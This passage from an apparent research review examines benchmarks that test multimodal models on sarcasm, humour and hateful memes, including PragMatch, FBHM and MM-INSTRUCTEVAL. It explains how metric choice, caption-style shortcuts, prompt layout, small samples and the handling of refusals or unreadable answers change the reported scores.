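| Does this pair contain a punchline? | 50% | 73.7% | 77.5% | 98.3% |
| Which of two captions gives the picture a punchline? | 50% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 97.7% |
| Which of four descriptions of the pair is right? | 25% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 90.7% |

GPT-4o scored 13 points lower on the second question than on the first, even though the second looks easy, with a wrong caption that merely describes the picture. Guessing scores 50% on both questions. Many of GPT-4o's correct answers to the first question probably didn't depend on understanding how the caption and picture made the joke.

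All the models that Ouyang and colleagues compared across captions did worse with the synonyms and opposites than with the original words. A drop with opposites could mean a model ignored the change in meaning. The drop with synonyms is harder to interpret, because jokes depend on exact wording and GPT-3.5 may have spoiled some of them. The high human scores suggest this didn't happen often, but they come from three undergraduates who answered 100 questions of each kind.

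The selection of pairs also made the questions easier for people. For newly collected pairs, Ouyang and colleagues asked more than ten people whether the pair made them laugh, and assigned a label only if over 80% agreed. This removes the doubtful cases that lower human scores on other sarcasm datasets. The models are also old now, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

### Sarcasm or just the wrong caption?

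A clash between picture and words can be sarcastic, but a caption about a birthday cake under a photo of dark clouds is probably a mistake. *PragMatch* (August 2026) tests whether models can distinguish such mistakes from pragmatic incongruity, a clash that the author intends and the reader can interpret.

The benchmark takes 1,000 images from sarcastic posts in MMSD2.0 and gives each three captions, making 3,000 pairs. The table below shows how this might look for the weather tweet, with invented captions in the last two rows.

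| Caption | Example for a photo of dark clouds | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | "What a wonderful weather!" | Sarcastic |
| Mismatched | "A lighthouse on a rocky coast under a grey sky" | Not sarcastic |
| Literal | "Dark clouds above an empty field" | Not sarcastic |

The sarcastic caption comes from the original post, and a language model wrote the literal one. The mismatched caption describes a different image. Software picked out five images that looked similar to the original and chose one whose content was only loosely related, so the caption is wrong for the picture but not absurd.

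The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of images for which a model labels both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption correctly. Tossing a coin for each caption would give 25%. The next table shows zero-shot results, with AUROC calculated from each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

| | Sarcastic captions right | Mismatched captions right | Literal captions right | Paired accuracy | AUROC, sarcastic against mismatched |
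|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 7.4% | 66.9% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4% | 96.7% | 39.2% | 10.2% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9% | 99.3% | 84.8% | 13.4% | 90.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5% | 85.9% | 43.1% | 50.6% | 85.5% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 78.9% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 73.9% | 93.5% |
| People | 71.5% | 100.0% | 93.5% | 71.5% | – |

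The human figures come from two annotators who judged 400 pairs. They never mistook a mismatched caption for sarcasm, so all their mistakes were sarcastic captions that they read as sincere. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.518.

Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest model tested, did about as well as the annotators. The very low scores came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they shouldn't be generalized to all multimodal models.

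The six models here mostly don't count every mismatch between image and text as sarcasm, although GPT-5.4's many false alarms on MMSD had suggested that models might. *PragMatch* describes LLaVA as doing so, but LLaVA wrongly called 57% of the literal captions sarcastic and only 14% of the mismatched ones. If it answered "sarcastic" because the caption clashed with the picture, it should have made this error more often on the mismatched captions. GPT-5.4 wasn't among the six models, so its false alarms remain unexplained.

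### How good ranking can produce bad answers

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an AUROC of 90.0% but a paired accuracy of 13.4%, about half what guessing would give. Both can be true because AUROC measures only whether sarcastic captions get higher scores than mismatched ones, while paired accuracy depends on the model's answers. These four invented images show the difference.

| Image | Probability of "yes" for the sarcastic caption | Probability of "yes" for the mismatched caption | Both right with a cut-off of 0.50? | Both right with a cut-off of 0.15? |
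|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.35 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.25 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.09 | 0.04 | No | No |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to compare a sarcastic caption with a mismatched one. The sarcastic caption has the higher probability in 15 of them, so AUROC is 15/16, or 94%. But the model answers "yes" only when the probability exceeds 0.50, which happens for just one sarcastic caption. It gets every mismatched caption right and the other three sarcastic ones wrong, so its paired accuracy is 25%. With a cut-off of 0.15, the same model's paired accuracy would be 75%.

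Qwen2.5-VL-7B behaves like this invented model. It answers "no" to nearly everything, so it gets almost every mismatched caption right, and its paired accuracy is close to the share of sarcastic captions it recognises. A program that always answered "no" would have a paired accuracy of zero. A score below 25% therefore shows that a model favours one answer, not that it has less information than a coin toss. InternVL2.5-8B also favours "no", but its AUROC of 66.9% shows that its scores separate the two kinds of caption much less well than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's do, so a different cut-off would help it less.

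### What the captions give away

Even the high AUROC doesn't prove that Qwen2.5-VL-7B related the captions to the pictures. People wrote the sarcastic captions on social media, while language models wrote the other two kinds, and the styles are easy to tell apart. For example, 37.6% of the sarcastic captions contain a placeholder for a user's name. *PragMatch* trained a simple classifier on the captions alone, and it labelled 99.6% of them correctly and got both captions right for 99.3% of the images.

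This is a serious weakness, because a benchmark meant to test the relation between image and text can be solved almost perfectly by recognising who wrote the text. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the multimodal models weren't, so its score proves that the shortcut exists, not that the models used it. Removing the images gives some evidence on whether they did. The table shows paired accuracy on the main benchmark and on a second version built from the test part of MMSD2.0.

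| Model | Main version, with image | Main version, no image | Second version, with image | Second version, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.4% | 47.1% | 25.3% | 17.3% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.2% | 2.6% | 15.1% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.4% | 55.3% | 31.1% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 50.6% | 71.6% | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 52.2% | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9% | 53.8% | 75.5% | 44.2% |

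On the main version, three of the four small models that *PragMatch* focuses on did far better without the image. LLaVA matched the human score without images. The obvious conclusion is that these models judge the text and that the image makes their answers worse.

But the question changed along with the input. With an image, the prompt asks whether the caption is sarcastic "with respect to the image", and without one, it asks whether the text is sarcastic. A model that tends to answer "no" to the first question may answer "yes" more often to the second, which would raise its paired accuracy regardless of how it uses images. The result also didn't recur on the second version, where five of the six models did worse without the image. The same language model generated both the mismatched and literal captions in that version, which may have removed one of the differences in style.

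Without the image, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 20 points lower on the main version and 31 points lower on the second. This is the best evidence in these results that a model's correct answers depended on the image, though the change of prompt affects this comparison as well.

### Adding and removing surface cues

Another experiment in *PragMatch* edits a caption and compares the model's answers before and after, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the captions. Adding "lol" to a caption that belongs to another picture shouldn't make it sarcastic. The next table shows the share of mismatched captions that four models still labelled correctly after such edits.

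| Model | No change | Word such as "lol" or "ironic" added | Hashtags, capitals or similar added | False claim about text in the image added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 98.0% | 91.0% | 94.7% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3% | 78.9% | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.9% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3% | 23.9% | 84.2% | 63.5% |

InternVL2.5-8B answers "no" to almost everything, so the cues had little chance to change its answers, which makes it look robust. The result for Qwen3-VL-32B is more informative. It did as well as people on the original captions, but a single informal word was enough to make it misjudge about three-quarters of the mismatched ones.

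Removing cues from the sarcastic captions had a much smaller effect. Without hashtags and similar marks, Qwen3-VL-32B recognised 86.4% of the affected captions as sarcastic, compared with an average of 87.4% before any removal. It can evidently recognise sarcasm without such cues, but an added word can override its other inferences. When the test combined both changes, its paired accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.3%.

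Not all of these changed answers are clearly mistakes. People write "lol" when they are joking, so it gives a reader some reason to look for a joke. Three annotators judged 150 of the edited captions and found that the edit left the correct label unchanged in 94% of them, which supports the benchmark's scoring for most cases. The false claims differ because a model could check them against the image. They add a sentence saying that the words "Yeah, right." appear there. LLaVA's fall to 9.4% suggests that it usually relied on the caption without checking the image.

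### One meme, ten target groups

*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on hateful memes using sets of near-identical memes in which only the target changes. Each of its 500 base memes has ten versions, aimed at or mentioning Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants or disabled people. In an ordinary dataset, a model may do badly on memes about one group because those memes use a more difficult kind of joke. Keeping the joke constant rules out that explanation.

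The memes also cover 25 rhetorical forms, including visual metaphor, sarcasm and counterspeech, which is speech that opposes hate. Bhaskar and colleagues set aside 500 memes for training and tested models on the other 4,500, of which 3,000 are hateful. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores, assuming that every meme received one of the two labels. No model in the table was trained for the task.

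| Model | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes | Macro-F1 on FBHM | Accuracy on FBHM | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 50.2 | 58.4% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 52.4 | 56.6% | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 46.0 | 54.8% | 71% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 46.8 | 56.7% | 75% | 80% |
| Pixtral-12B | 58.7 | 41.5 | 65.4% | 97% | 98% |

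On FBHM, GPT-5-mini flagged hateful and harmless memes at almost the same rate, so its verdicts gave practically no information about which memes were hateful. All three open models flagged harmless memes at a higher rate than hateful ones.

By accuracy, Pixtral is the best of the five. A program that answers "hateful" every time shows why that means nothing:

- Its accuracy is 3,000/4,500, or 66.7%.
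- For the class "hateful", precision is 0.667 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.667 × 1 ÷ 1.667 = 0.80.
- For the class "not hateful", it finds nothing, so F1 is 0.
- Its macro-F1 is (0.80 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.40, or 40.0 on the scale of the table.

Pixtral's 65.4% and 41.5 are nearly the same as the program's 66.7% and 40.0. Its correct answers were right for almost the same reason as the program's, which is that most memes in the test set are hateful. Pixtral could have reached every one of them without combining the picture and the words.

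### How much weight can the fall in scores bear?

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models exploit patterns specific to existing datasets instead of reasoning about image and text together. Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on Hateful Memes, which raised its macro-F1 on that dataset from 68.3 to 74.1 but left its FBHM score at about 46.

The low scores themselves prove less, because Bhaskar and colleagues chose kinds of memes that current models often get wrong. Many of the harmless memes use words that usually accompany hate. Models commonly flagged counterspeech as hateful and missed hostility expressed through irony. These mistakes matter, since people who speak up against hate could have their posts removed, but FBHM can't show how often models would make them on ordinary memes.

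The 4,500 test memes are also not independent, because they consist of ten versions each of 450 base memes. A model that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand most of the other nine. If GPT-5-mini always gave all ten versions the same answer, the margin of error on its accuracy would be about ±4.6 points instead of ±1.4. Its 23-point fall in macro-F1 is too large for this to matter, but results for single forms are much less certain. Each form has on average only 18 base memes, which gives a margin of error of up to about ±23 points.

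The ten versions may not always deserve the same label, because a stereotype about one group may make no sense when applied to another. Two experts agreed well on the 500 base memes (kappa 0.84), but this doesn't show whether the labels fit the variants. A researcher who later reviewed 200 test memes agreed with 188 of the labels and found eight borderline, so labelling errors probably explain little of the fall.

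The choice of models limits the conclusion more. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini are smaller, cheaper models in their families, and the open models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the largest models of late 2026 would do.

There is also some evidence that the models had more relevant information than they used in their answers. Bhaskar and colleagues used the 500 training memes to learn a small set of numbers that they add to a model's internal calculations, without changing the model itself. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's macro-F1 on FBHM from 46.0 to 72.8. Such a small adjustment, learned from variations of only 50 base memes, is unlikely to have taught the model to interpret memes from scratch. It may instead have corrected the model's tendency to flag any meme with suspicious vocabulary.

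It may also have introduced a new shortcut. The training and test memes use the same 25 forms, and five of those forms are harmless contrasts and counterspeech. A model that learned to recognise these forms could label many memes correctly without working out what each one means.

### Covering parts of a meme

To find out what the adjusted model relied on, Bhaskar and colleagues took 200 of its predictions, covered one part of each meme at a time, and recorded whether the answer changed. The sample included 50 hateful memes that the model had flagged correctly. For 42 of these, covering any single part of the words or the picture did not change the answer. Bhaskar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model combines everything into one robust overall impression.

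The opposite interpretation is at least as plausible. "Love the way you smell today" is an insult only because of the skunk, so a model that combined text and image should change its answer when either is removed. An answer that never changes may rest on clues that appear in several places, or on a general tendency to answer "hateful". But the method covers only one region at a time, and enough of the skunk might remain visible to preserve the insult, so an unchanged answer doesn't rule out combination either. The clearest cases in which the correct answer depended on both text and image are the five memes, out of 50, where covering some of the words changed the answer and so did covering some of the picture.

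## How much do the prompt and the scoring change the result?

In *MM-BIGBENCH* and *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*, Yang and colleagues report each model's best result from ten prompts. The same model can do much worse on the same posts when the prompt has a different layout. Its score can also change by many points depending on how the tester treats an answer that fits none of the permitted labels.

### Ten prompts for every dataset

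In *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*, Yang and colleagues tested 45 language models on 16 datasets, with ten prompts for each dataset. The method comes from *MM-BIGBENCH*, which tested 20 models on 14 datasets with ten prompts per dataset, producing 2,800 accuracy scores.

All ten prompts for a dataset contain the same task name, definition and output format, followed by the text of the post. Some then add a question, and some repeat the labels as answer choices. They also differ in cue words, such as "Question:" and "Answer:". Yang and colleagues varied these features because developers train their models on particular layouts, and a model may respond best to one used in its training. Since the task stays the same, a model that fully understood it would score about the same with all ten prompts.

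### Four measures and a worked example

Yang and colleagues derive four measures from a model's accuracy with each prompt on each dataset:

- Best performance is the model's highest accuracy with any of the ten prompts.
- Mean relative gain compares the model with all the models tested. For each prompt, gain = 100 × (the model's accuracy − the average accuracy of all models) ÷ the average accuracy of all models. The final figure is the mean over the ten prompts.
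- Stability is the standard deviation of the model's ten accuracies, √(mean of (accuracy − the model's own average)²). A lower value means a steadier model.
- Adaptability shows which prompts suit a model. On each dataset, the model's three best prompts each take one place, which makes 14 × 3 = 42 places on 14 datasets. A prompt that takes 7 of them scores 7/42, or 16.7%. The average is 10% and the maximum 33.3%.

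The table applies the first three measures to two invented models and two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Best performance | Mean relative gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 80 | −1.35% | 15 |
| Model B | 66 | 64 | 65 | 66 | +1.35% | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 73 | 57 | 65 | – | – | – |

With prompt 1, A scores 7 points above the average of 73, a gain of 9.59%. With prompt 2, it scores 7 points below the average of 57, a loss of 12.28%. A's mean gain is −1.35%, and B's figures are the same with the signs reversed. Although their average accuracies are equal, A wins on best performance, while B wins on gain and stability. B has the higher mean gain because 7 points are a larger share of 57 than of 73.

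A is the better choice for someone who can find out in advance that prompt 1 works well, but B is safer if many people will write their own prompts. Adaptability doesn't help with this choice, because it uses only how the prompts rank by score. Both models do better with prompt 1, so they look alike on this measure, even though the wrong prompt lowers A's score by 30 points and B's by only 2.

*MM-BIGBENCH* reports a real case like this for hateful memes. ChatGPT, which received only the words, had a best performance of 60.8%, compared with 58.2% for InstructBLIP. But InstructBLIP had the higher mean relative gain (64.4% to 59.0%), and its performance varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points compared with 6.9.

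The choice of measure also affects how multimodal models compare with text-only ones. Most of the multimodal models had lower total scores, but Yang and colleagues calculated the totals from best performances. The multimodal models Lynx and LLaMA-Adapter-v2 have lower totals than all four text-only LLaMA models. However, their mean relative gains, averaged over the same ten datasets, are higher than those of all four, at −3% and −10% compared with −15% to −34%. The LLaMA models did well with a suitable prompt and badly with many of the others.

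### Which prompts worked best?

Yang and colleagues also computed a gain for each prompt, which compares a model's accuracy using that prompt with its average accuracy over all ten prompts. The table gives each prompt's mean gain over the 20 models.

| Prompt | Layout | MVSA-Single | Sarcasm | Hateful memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "Label:" | +32% | +24% | +12% |
| 2 | Has a question, with the cues "Question:" and "Answer:" | +40% | +24% | +24% |
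| 3 | Instruction-and-response template with a first style of answer choices | −27% | −34% | −4% |
| 4 | Same question as 2, without the cues | −26% | +25% | −2% |
| 5 | Prompt 2 with the first style of answer choices | −9% | −8% | +13% |
| 6 | Conversation between a person and an AI assistant | +14% | −1% | −15% |
| 7 | Prompt 2 with a second style of answer choices | +28% | +26% | +22% |
| 8 | No question and no cue for the answer | −9% | −17% | −16% |
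| 9 | Instruction-and-response template with the question as a separate input | −16% | −22% | −16% |
| 10 | A user's turn in a chat, with a marker for the answer | −26% | −18% | −17% |

Prompts 2 and 7, both in a question-and-answer format, did best overall. On average they accounted for 17% and 16% of a model's top-three places, compared with 4% for prompt 8. Yang and colleagues suggest that the format helps because the models' training included many questions and answers. They didn't test this, but comparing prompts 2 and 4 provides a partial check, since they differ mainly in the cue words. On MVSA-Single, removing the cues turned a gain of 40% into a loss of 26%. On sarcasm it made no difference, so the cues don't always help.

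Adding answer choices had mixed effects. In the ScienceQA prompts, the first style puts a letter before each choice and the second joins the choices with "or". Compared with prompt 2, the first style raised the average gain on three of the ten main datasets and the second on four. Both helped on ScienceQA and on relation extraction, where a model has to choose from 19 labels and a reminder of the options is probably more useful. Both did slightly worse than prompt 2 on hateful memes. On sarcasm, the first style did much worse than the second, although both offer the same choices. The style of the choices also affected the results in the later *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*.

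These averages are a poor guide to the best prompt for a particular model. Prompt 8 did badly overall but gave three of the 20 models, including ChatGPT, their best result on hateful memes. Seven of the ten prompts were the best, or tied for best, for at least one model on that dataset. BLIP-2 and Flan-T5-XXL, the language model it uses, did unusually well with prompts 9 and 10, although most other models did badly with them. Prompt 2 was among the three best for Fromage, an early multimodal model, on 13 of the 14 datasets.

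Yang and colleagues published stability figures only for the four strongest models, because a model can perform consistently but poorly. The next table gives the standard deviations in percentage points.

| Model | MVSA-Single | Twitter-2015 | Sarcasm | Hateful memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (words only) | 13.44 | 2.53 | 9.75 | 6.90 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (words only) | 10.84 | 9.63 | 1.75 | 0.93 |
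| BLIP-2 | 5.46 | 9.04 | 1.52 | 0.69 |
| InstructBLIP | 4.15 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

For three of the four models, changing the prompt barely affected the results on sarcasm and hate but changed them a lot on sentiment. Sentiment has a third label, "neutral", and a small change in wording may move many posts into or out of it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes it less sensitive to the prompt. InstructBLIP, which is BLIP-2 with such training, was less sensitive than BLIP-2 on eight of the ten main datasets. But the difference on hateful memes was only 0.04 points, and one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule. They also point out that OpenFlamingo and Fromage, which lack this training, strongly preferred certain prompts. This finding is based on the adaptability measure, which shows how consistently a model does better with a prompt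 but not by how many points.

### Better understanding or readable answers?

These prompt findings all come from models available in 2023, many of which could barely follow the instruction to return a label. The published figures show roughly how serious this problem was.

Average accuracy on hateful memes over all models and prompts was about 35%, below the 50% that guessing between the two labels would give. The 35% follows from InstructBLIP's results. Its best score was 58.2%, and its standard deviation was so small that its average over the ten prompts must have been at least 56%. Its mean relative gain was 64%, so it scored about 1.64 times as much as the average model. BLIP-2's and Flan-T5-XXL's figures give the same result. Only the four models in the stability table averaged more than 50%, and the other 16 averaged about 40% or less.

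Scores so far below chance suggest that the scoring failed to recognise many answers as labels. If the recognised answers were right at least half the time, they made up at most about 70% of all answers.

A 24% relative gain for prompt 2 on hateful memes would take an average model from 35% to 43%, which is still worse than guessing. Much of the gain probably came from weak models printing a valid label more often, not from better detection. Models that already printed valid labels reliably, such as BLIP-2, gained almost nothing from switching prompts on this dataset. The advice to use a question-and-answer format may therefore matter little for a current model that returns "hateful" or "not hateful" whenever the prompt requires it.

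### What newer models add

*MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* extends the measures to newer models, but some of its figures contradict each other. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on sarcasm, Yang and colleagues report a best score of 64.3%, a standard deviation of 1.44 points and a mean relative gain of −26%. The first two figures imply an average of at least 60%. If that is 26% below the average model, the average model must score over 80%, which is more than the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B scored with its best prompt. The gains reported for newer models are therefore not reliable enough to rank them. If the standard deviation is right, prompt layout made little difference to this model's scores.

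Other results from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that a prompt's wording now matters less than the task it sets or the information it includes. In Chen and colleagues' sarcasm tests, the largest models gave fairly consistent answers when prompts were reworded, but Qwen2-VL-72B's answers changed a lot with the task. Basnet and colleagues found that a single worked example helped Gemma3. Paschalides and colleagues found that adding a definition of hate changed many predictions, but often didn't improve them.

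There is less evidence about step-by-step reasoning, where a model writes out its reasons before the label. It may plausibly help with memes, since a model that first describes the skunk and then the compliment might notice the clash. Results from related methods are mixed. Describing the image first helped da Silva and colleagues classify sentiment, though they also used a second, fine-tuned model. Xu and colleagues got lower accuracy on hateful memes when they added explanations to the training labels.

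None of these experiments isolates the effect of reasoning. A clean test would give one model the same memes twice, once asking for only the label and once asking for reasons followed by the label. It would also need to count unreadable answers in both conditions, because a long answer gives the scoring program more chances to pick the wrong word. Many recent models reason internally before they reply, so asking for only a label no longer guarantees an answer without reasoning.

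### Choosing the best of ten on the test set

Yang and colleagues describe best performance as an upper bound on what a model can do. That is a fair description, but readers can easily mistake best performance for the score they would get. Finding out which of the ten prompts did best requires the correct labels, which someone with new, unlabelled memes doesn't have.

Picking the highest score also rewards luck. Suppose someone labels 500 memes, half of them hateful, by tossing a coin. The expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or 2.24 percentage points. The highest of ten independent attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best performance is

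50 + 1.54 × 2.24 = 53.4%

With their best prompts, only five of the 20 models in *MM-BIGBENCH* did better than this on hateful memes, and three of the five received no images.

A real model gives many memes the same label whatever the prompt, so its ten attempts are not independent, and luck inflates the best score less than it would if they were. BLIP-2's scores on hateful memes varied so little that its best can't be more than about two points above its average. ChatGPT averaged roughly 55%, so its best score of 60.8% overstates its performance with a typical prompt by five or six points. Part of that difference is a real effect of the prompt and part is luck, and a single test set can't separate them. Choosing the prompt on one set of memes and reporting its score on another removes the inflation from luck.

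Best performance also favours models whose scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, because their highest scores are further above their average. If testers tried 50 prompts instead of ten, these models' best scores would rise further, even though the models hadn't changed.

### When the test has only 50 memes

Some closed models were too expensive to run on the full test sets. On declare-lab's *MM-InstructEval Leaderboard*, the benchmark's website, the GPT-4V results come from a random 10% of each test set and are listed on a separate page from the full results. In *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*, the four closed models tested on only about 50 memes scored 66%, 66%, 78% and 80%.

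A sample this small gives only a rough estimate. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a model that is 70% accurate.

| Dataset | Full test set | Margin | 10% sample | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSA-Single | 413 | ±4.4 points | 41 | ±14.0 points |
| Hateful memes | 500 | ±4.0 points | 50 | ±12.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 2,409 | ±1.8 points | 241 | ±5.8 points |
| TumEmo | 9,463 | ±0.9 points | 946 | ±2.9 points |

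A score of 70% on 50 memes is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 83%. The models that scored 78% and 80% differ by one meme. Even the gap between 66% and 80% is only seven memes, and chance could explain it if the scores came from independent samples. The sarcasm sample is nearly five times as large, so its scores are more reliable. Relation extraction scores are less reliable because the sample has only 64 items for 19 labels, or three or four per label.

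Reporting the best of ten prompts inflates scores more when the sample is small. If labels for 50 memes were guessed by coin toss, the best of ten independent rounds would average about 61% accuracy. A closed model tested with all ten prompts on 50 memes could therefore gain more from luck than an open model tested with the same prompts on all 500.

### Answers that fit no label

In *MM-BIGBENCH*, LLaVA-7B scored 22.8% with its best prompt on hateful memes, a task with two possible answers. That is 12 standard deviations below guessing, too far to be bad luck. Most of its answers were probably invalid, meaning they were not in the required form. If its valid answers about memes were right at least half the time, at least 54% of its answers were invalid. A model could in theory score this low by recognising hate and consistently giving the opposite label, but LLaVA-7B's results on other tasks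 suggest that invalid answers are the simpler explanation. It scored only 13.5% on sarcasm and got none of the 640 relation extraction items right, where choosing randomly among 19 labels would get about 34.

The accuracy formula is consistent with this. It counts an answer as correct only when the predicted label matches the true one, and it has no separate category for answers without a label, so an unreadable answer counts as a mistake.

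*MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* lists what appears to be the same model as LLaVA-v0-7B, but gives it 39.8% on hateful memes, up 17 points, and 43.2% on sarcasm, up 30. Its ScienceQA score is unchanged at 41.1%. Yang and colleagues don't explain the change, but they may have run the two tests again or extracted the labels from the answers differently. According to the documentation for InternVL, a family of open multimodal models, slight differences between testing toolkits are normal, as are small changes after a code update or on different hardware. A 30-point jump is much too large to explain this way. The benchmark's code is public, according to ecosyste.ms' *declare-lab/mm-instructeval*, so other researchers could run the model again and count its unreadable answers.

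Extracting a label from a reply can be hard, partly because "not hateful" contains the word "hateful". The next table shows how two simple scoring programs would treat four possible replies about a harmless meme.

| Reply | Program that requires exactly "not hateful" | Program that searches for "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| "not hateful" | Right | Wrong |
| "This meme is not hateful." | Wrong | Wrong |
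| "(b)", where choice (b) is "not hateful" | Wrong | No label found |
| "I can't help with this image." | Wrong | No label found |

A person would accept the first three replies as correct. The third also suggests a possible reason models scored badly on some datasets when the prompt used lettered choices. They may have answered with the letter alone, though Yang and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

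Closed models may have been scored on fewer memes than open ones. In *MM-BIGBENCH*, every open model's score on hateful memes matches a whole number of correct answers out of 500, but ChatGPT's 60.84% does not. The largest total, up to 500, that could give this score is 498 memes, with 303 correct. For Gemini-V's 68.32% in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*, the largest total is 483, with 330 correct. Some memes were probably left out of the calculation, perhaps because the model refused to answer or the company's filter blocked the request. If 17 memes were left out for Gemini-V and had instead been counted as wrong, its score would have been 66.0%. The effect is small here, but it means an open model may have lost points for an unusable answer while a closed one did not.

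Other researchers have dealt with unusable answers in different ways. Jin and colleagues reported how often a model followed the required format, da Silva and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 no score, and Song and colleagues used a second language model to extract the answers. It is unclear how *Beyond Accuracy* counted the answers from Claude 3 Haiku that apparently had no usable label.

How refusals are scored can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a test has 250 hateful memes and 250 harmless ones. A model refuses to judge 100 memes, 80 of them hateful, and labels 280 of the other 400 correctly.

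| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 280 ÷ 500 | 56% |
| Count them as "not hateful" | (280 + 20) ÷ 500 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 280 ÷ 400 | 70% |
| Count them as "hateful" | (280 + 80) ÷ 500 | 72% |

Each rule can be reasonable. A platform that holds back every post its model refuses to judge is in effect using the last rule, and a platform that leaves such posts online is using the second. Leaving refusals out gives the accuracy on the memes the model judged, but it also changes the test. Only 170 of the remaining 400 memes (42.5%) are hateful, instead of half, and the excluded memes probably include some of the most extreme attacks.
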